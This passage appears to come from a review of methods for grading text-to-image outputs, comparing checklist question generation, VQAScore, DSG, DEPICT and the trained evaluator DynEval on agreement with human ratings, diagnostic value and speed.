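#### Good questions that lower agreement

The researchers also removed checklist items one at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. In the checklists that had moved its scores away from people's, about 40% of the items brought the scores closer again when removed. A single item usually had a small effect.

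Furuhashi and colleagues then read 102 of these apparently harmful items and found more than 85% of them usable. Of the usable ones, 77% matched criteria in checklists written by people. They take this as a sign that the human ratings are inconsistent. They may be partly right, since the experts' ratings of the INFOBENCH responses correlated at only 0.353 on the easy set and 0.519 on the hard set.

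But a sensible question can lower agreement even if the ratings are sound. A small model like Qwen2.5-7B may answer the question wrongly or give it too much weight in the final verdict. If the recommendation letter has 230 words, the model might mark it down heavily for missing the 250-word target when a person would hardly care. Having people answer the same questions would help separate these explanations.

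### Training a model to do the grading

The methods described so far use general-purpose models, but researchers can also train a model specifically to grade images. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) used a large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to write questions about images and score each one from 1 to 5. They trained two much smaller models on 250,000 of these examples, without any human ratings. The trained model writes and answers its own questions for each new prompt. It also lists the objects in the image and checks them for distortions, which an ordinary faithfulness checklist would not cover.

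Seven of the 11 benchmarks in the study have public human ratings. The larger of the two trained models, DynEval-4B, had the highest rank correlation on five of them. VQAScore ran on its original 2024 model in these comparisons, which put it at a disadvantage. Ramos and colleagues later ran it on Qwen3-VL-4B, the model from which Marjit and colleagues trained DynEval-4B:

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
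|---|---|---|---|
| DynEval-4B (trained) | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |
| VQAScore | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DSG | 0.437 | 0.610 | 0.489 |

Asking the base model a single question, with no extra training, beat DynEval-4B, which was trained from the same model, on two of the three benchmarks. DynEval-4B did far better on the third, TIFA160, perhaps because it learned to grade by checking details and the raters also graded that way.

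A trained evaluator also becomes outdated. VQAScore users can switch to a better model as soon as one comes out, but DynEval users have to wait for someone to train a new version. The smaller model probably repeats some of its teacher's mistakes too, since it learned to copy the teacher's scores.

### Diagnosis, accuracy and cost

A VQAScore of 0.3, like a CLIPScore or a single rating, doesn't show which detail is wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* makes the same criticism of single scores in general. Separate questions let a developer group the failures and see what to work on. Marjit and colleagues used DynEval to compare 36 image generators in 42 categories and found that even the strongest group had trouble with counting several objects and with unusual sizes.

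The diagnosis is less reliable for a single image. The best answerer in the 2026 test by Ban and colleagues was right on 93% of questions, so a checklist of 18 questions would contain more than one wrong answer on average. A developer should look at the image before acting on a reported fault. Totals over hundreds of images are more reliable, unless the answerer is especially bad at one category, such as counting.

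Checklists are also weak at ranking images because they produce ties. In Ramos and colleagues' tests, DSG gave a perfect score to between 31% and 41% of the images. VQAScore had a different problem with the small Qwen3-VL-4B model, where most of its scores were close to 0 or 1. DEPICT spread its scores more evenly.

Asking one question about the whole output is also much faster. On GenAI-Bench, VQAScore took 0.099 seconds per image, compared with 0.379 for DSG and 0.492 for DEPICT. The fivefold difference between VQAScore and DEPICT matters when filtering millions of captioned photos, because each photo has its own caption and needs new questions. A benchmark reuses each prompt's questions across generators, so each extra image needs only about six or seven short model calls with DEPICT and one with VQAScore.
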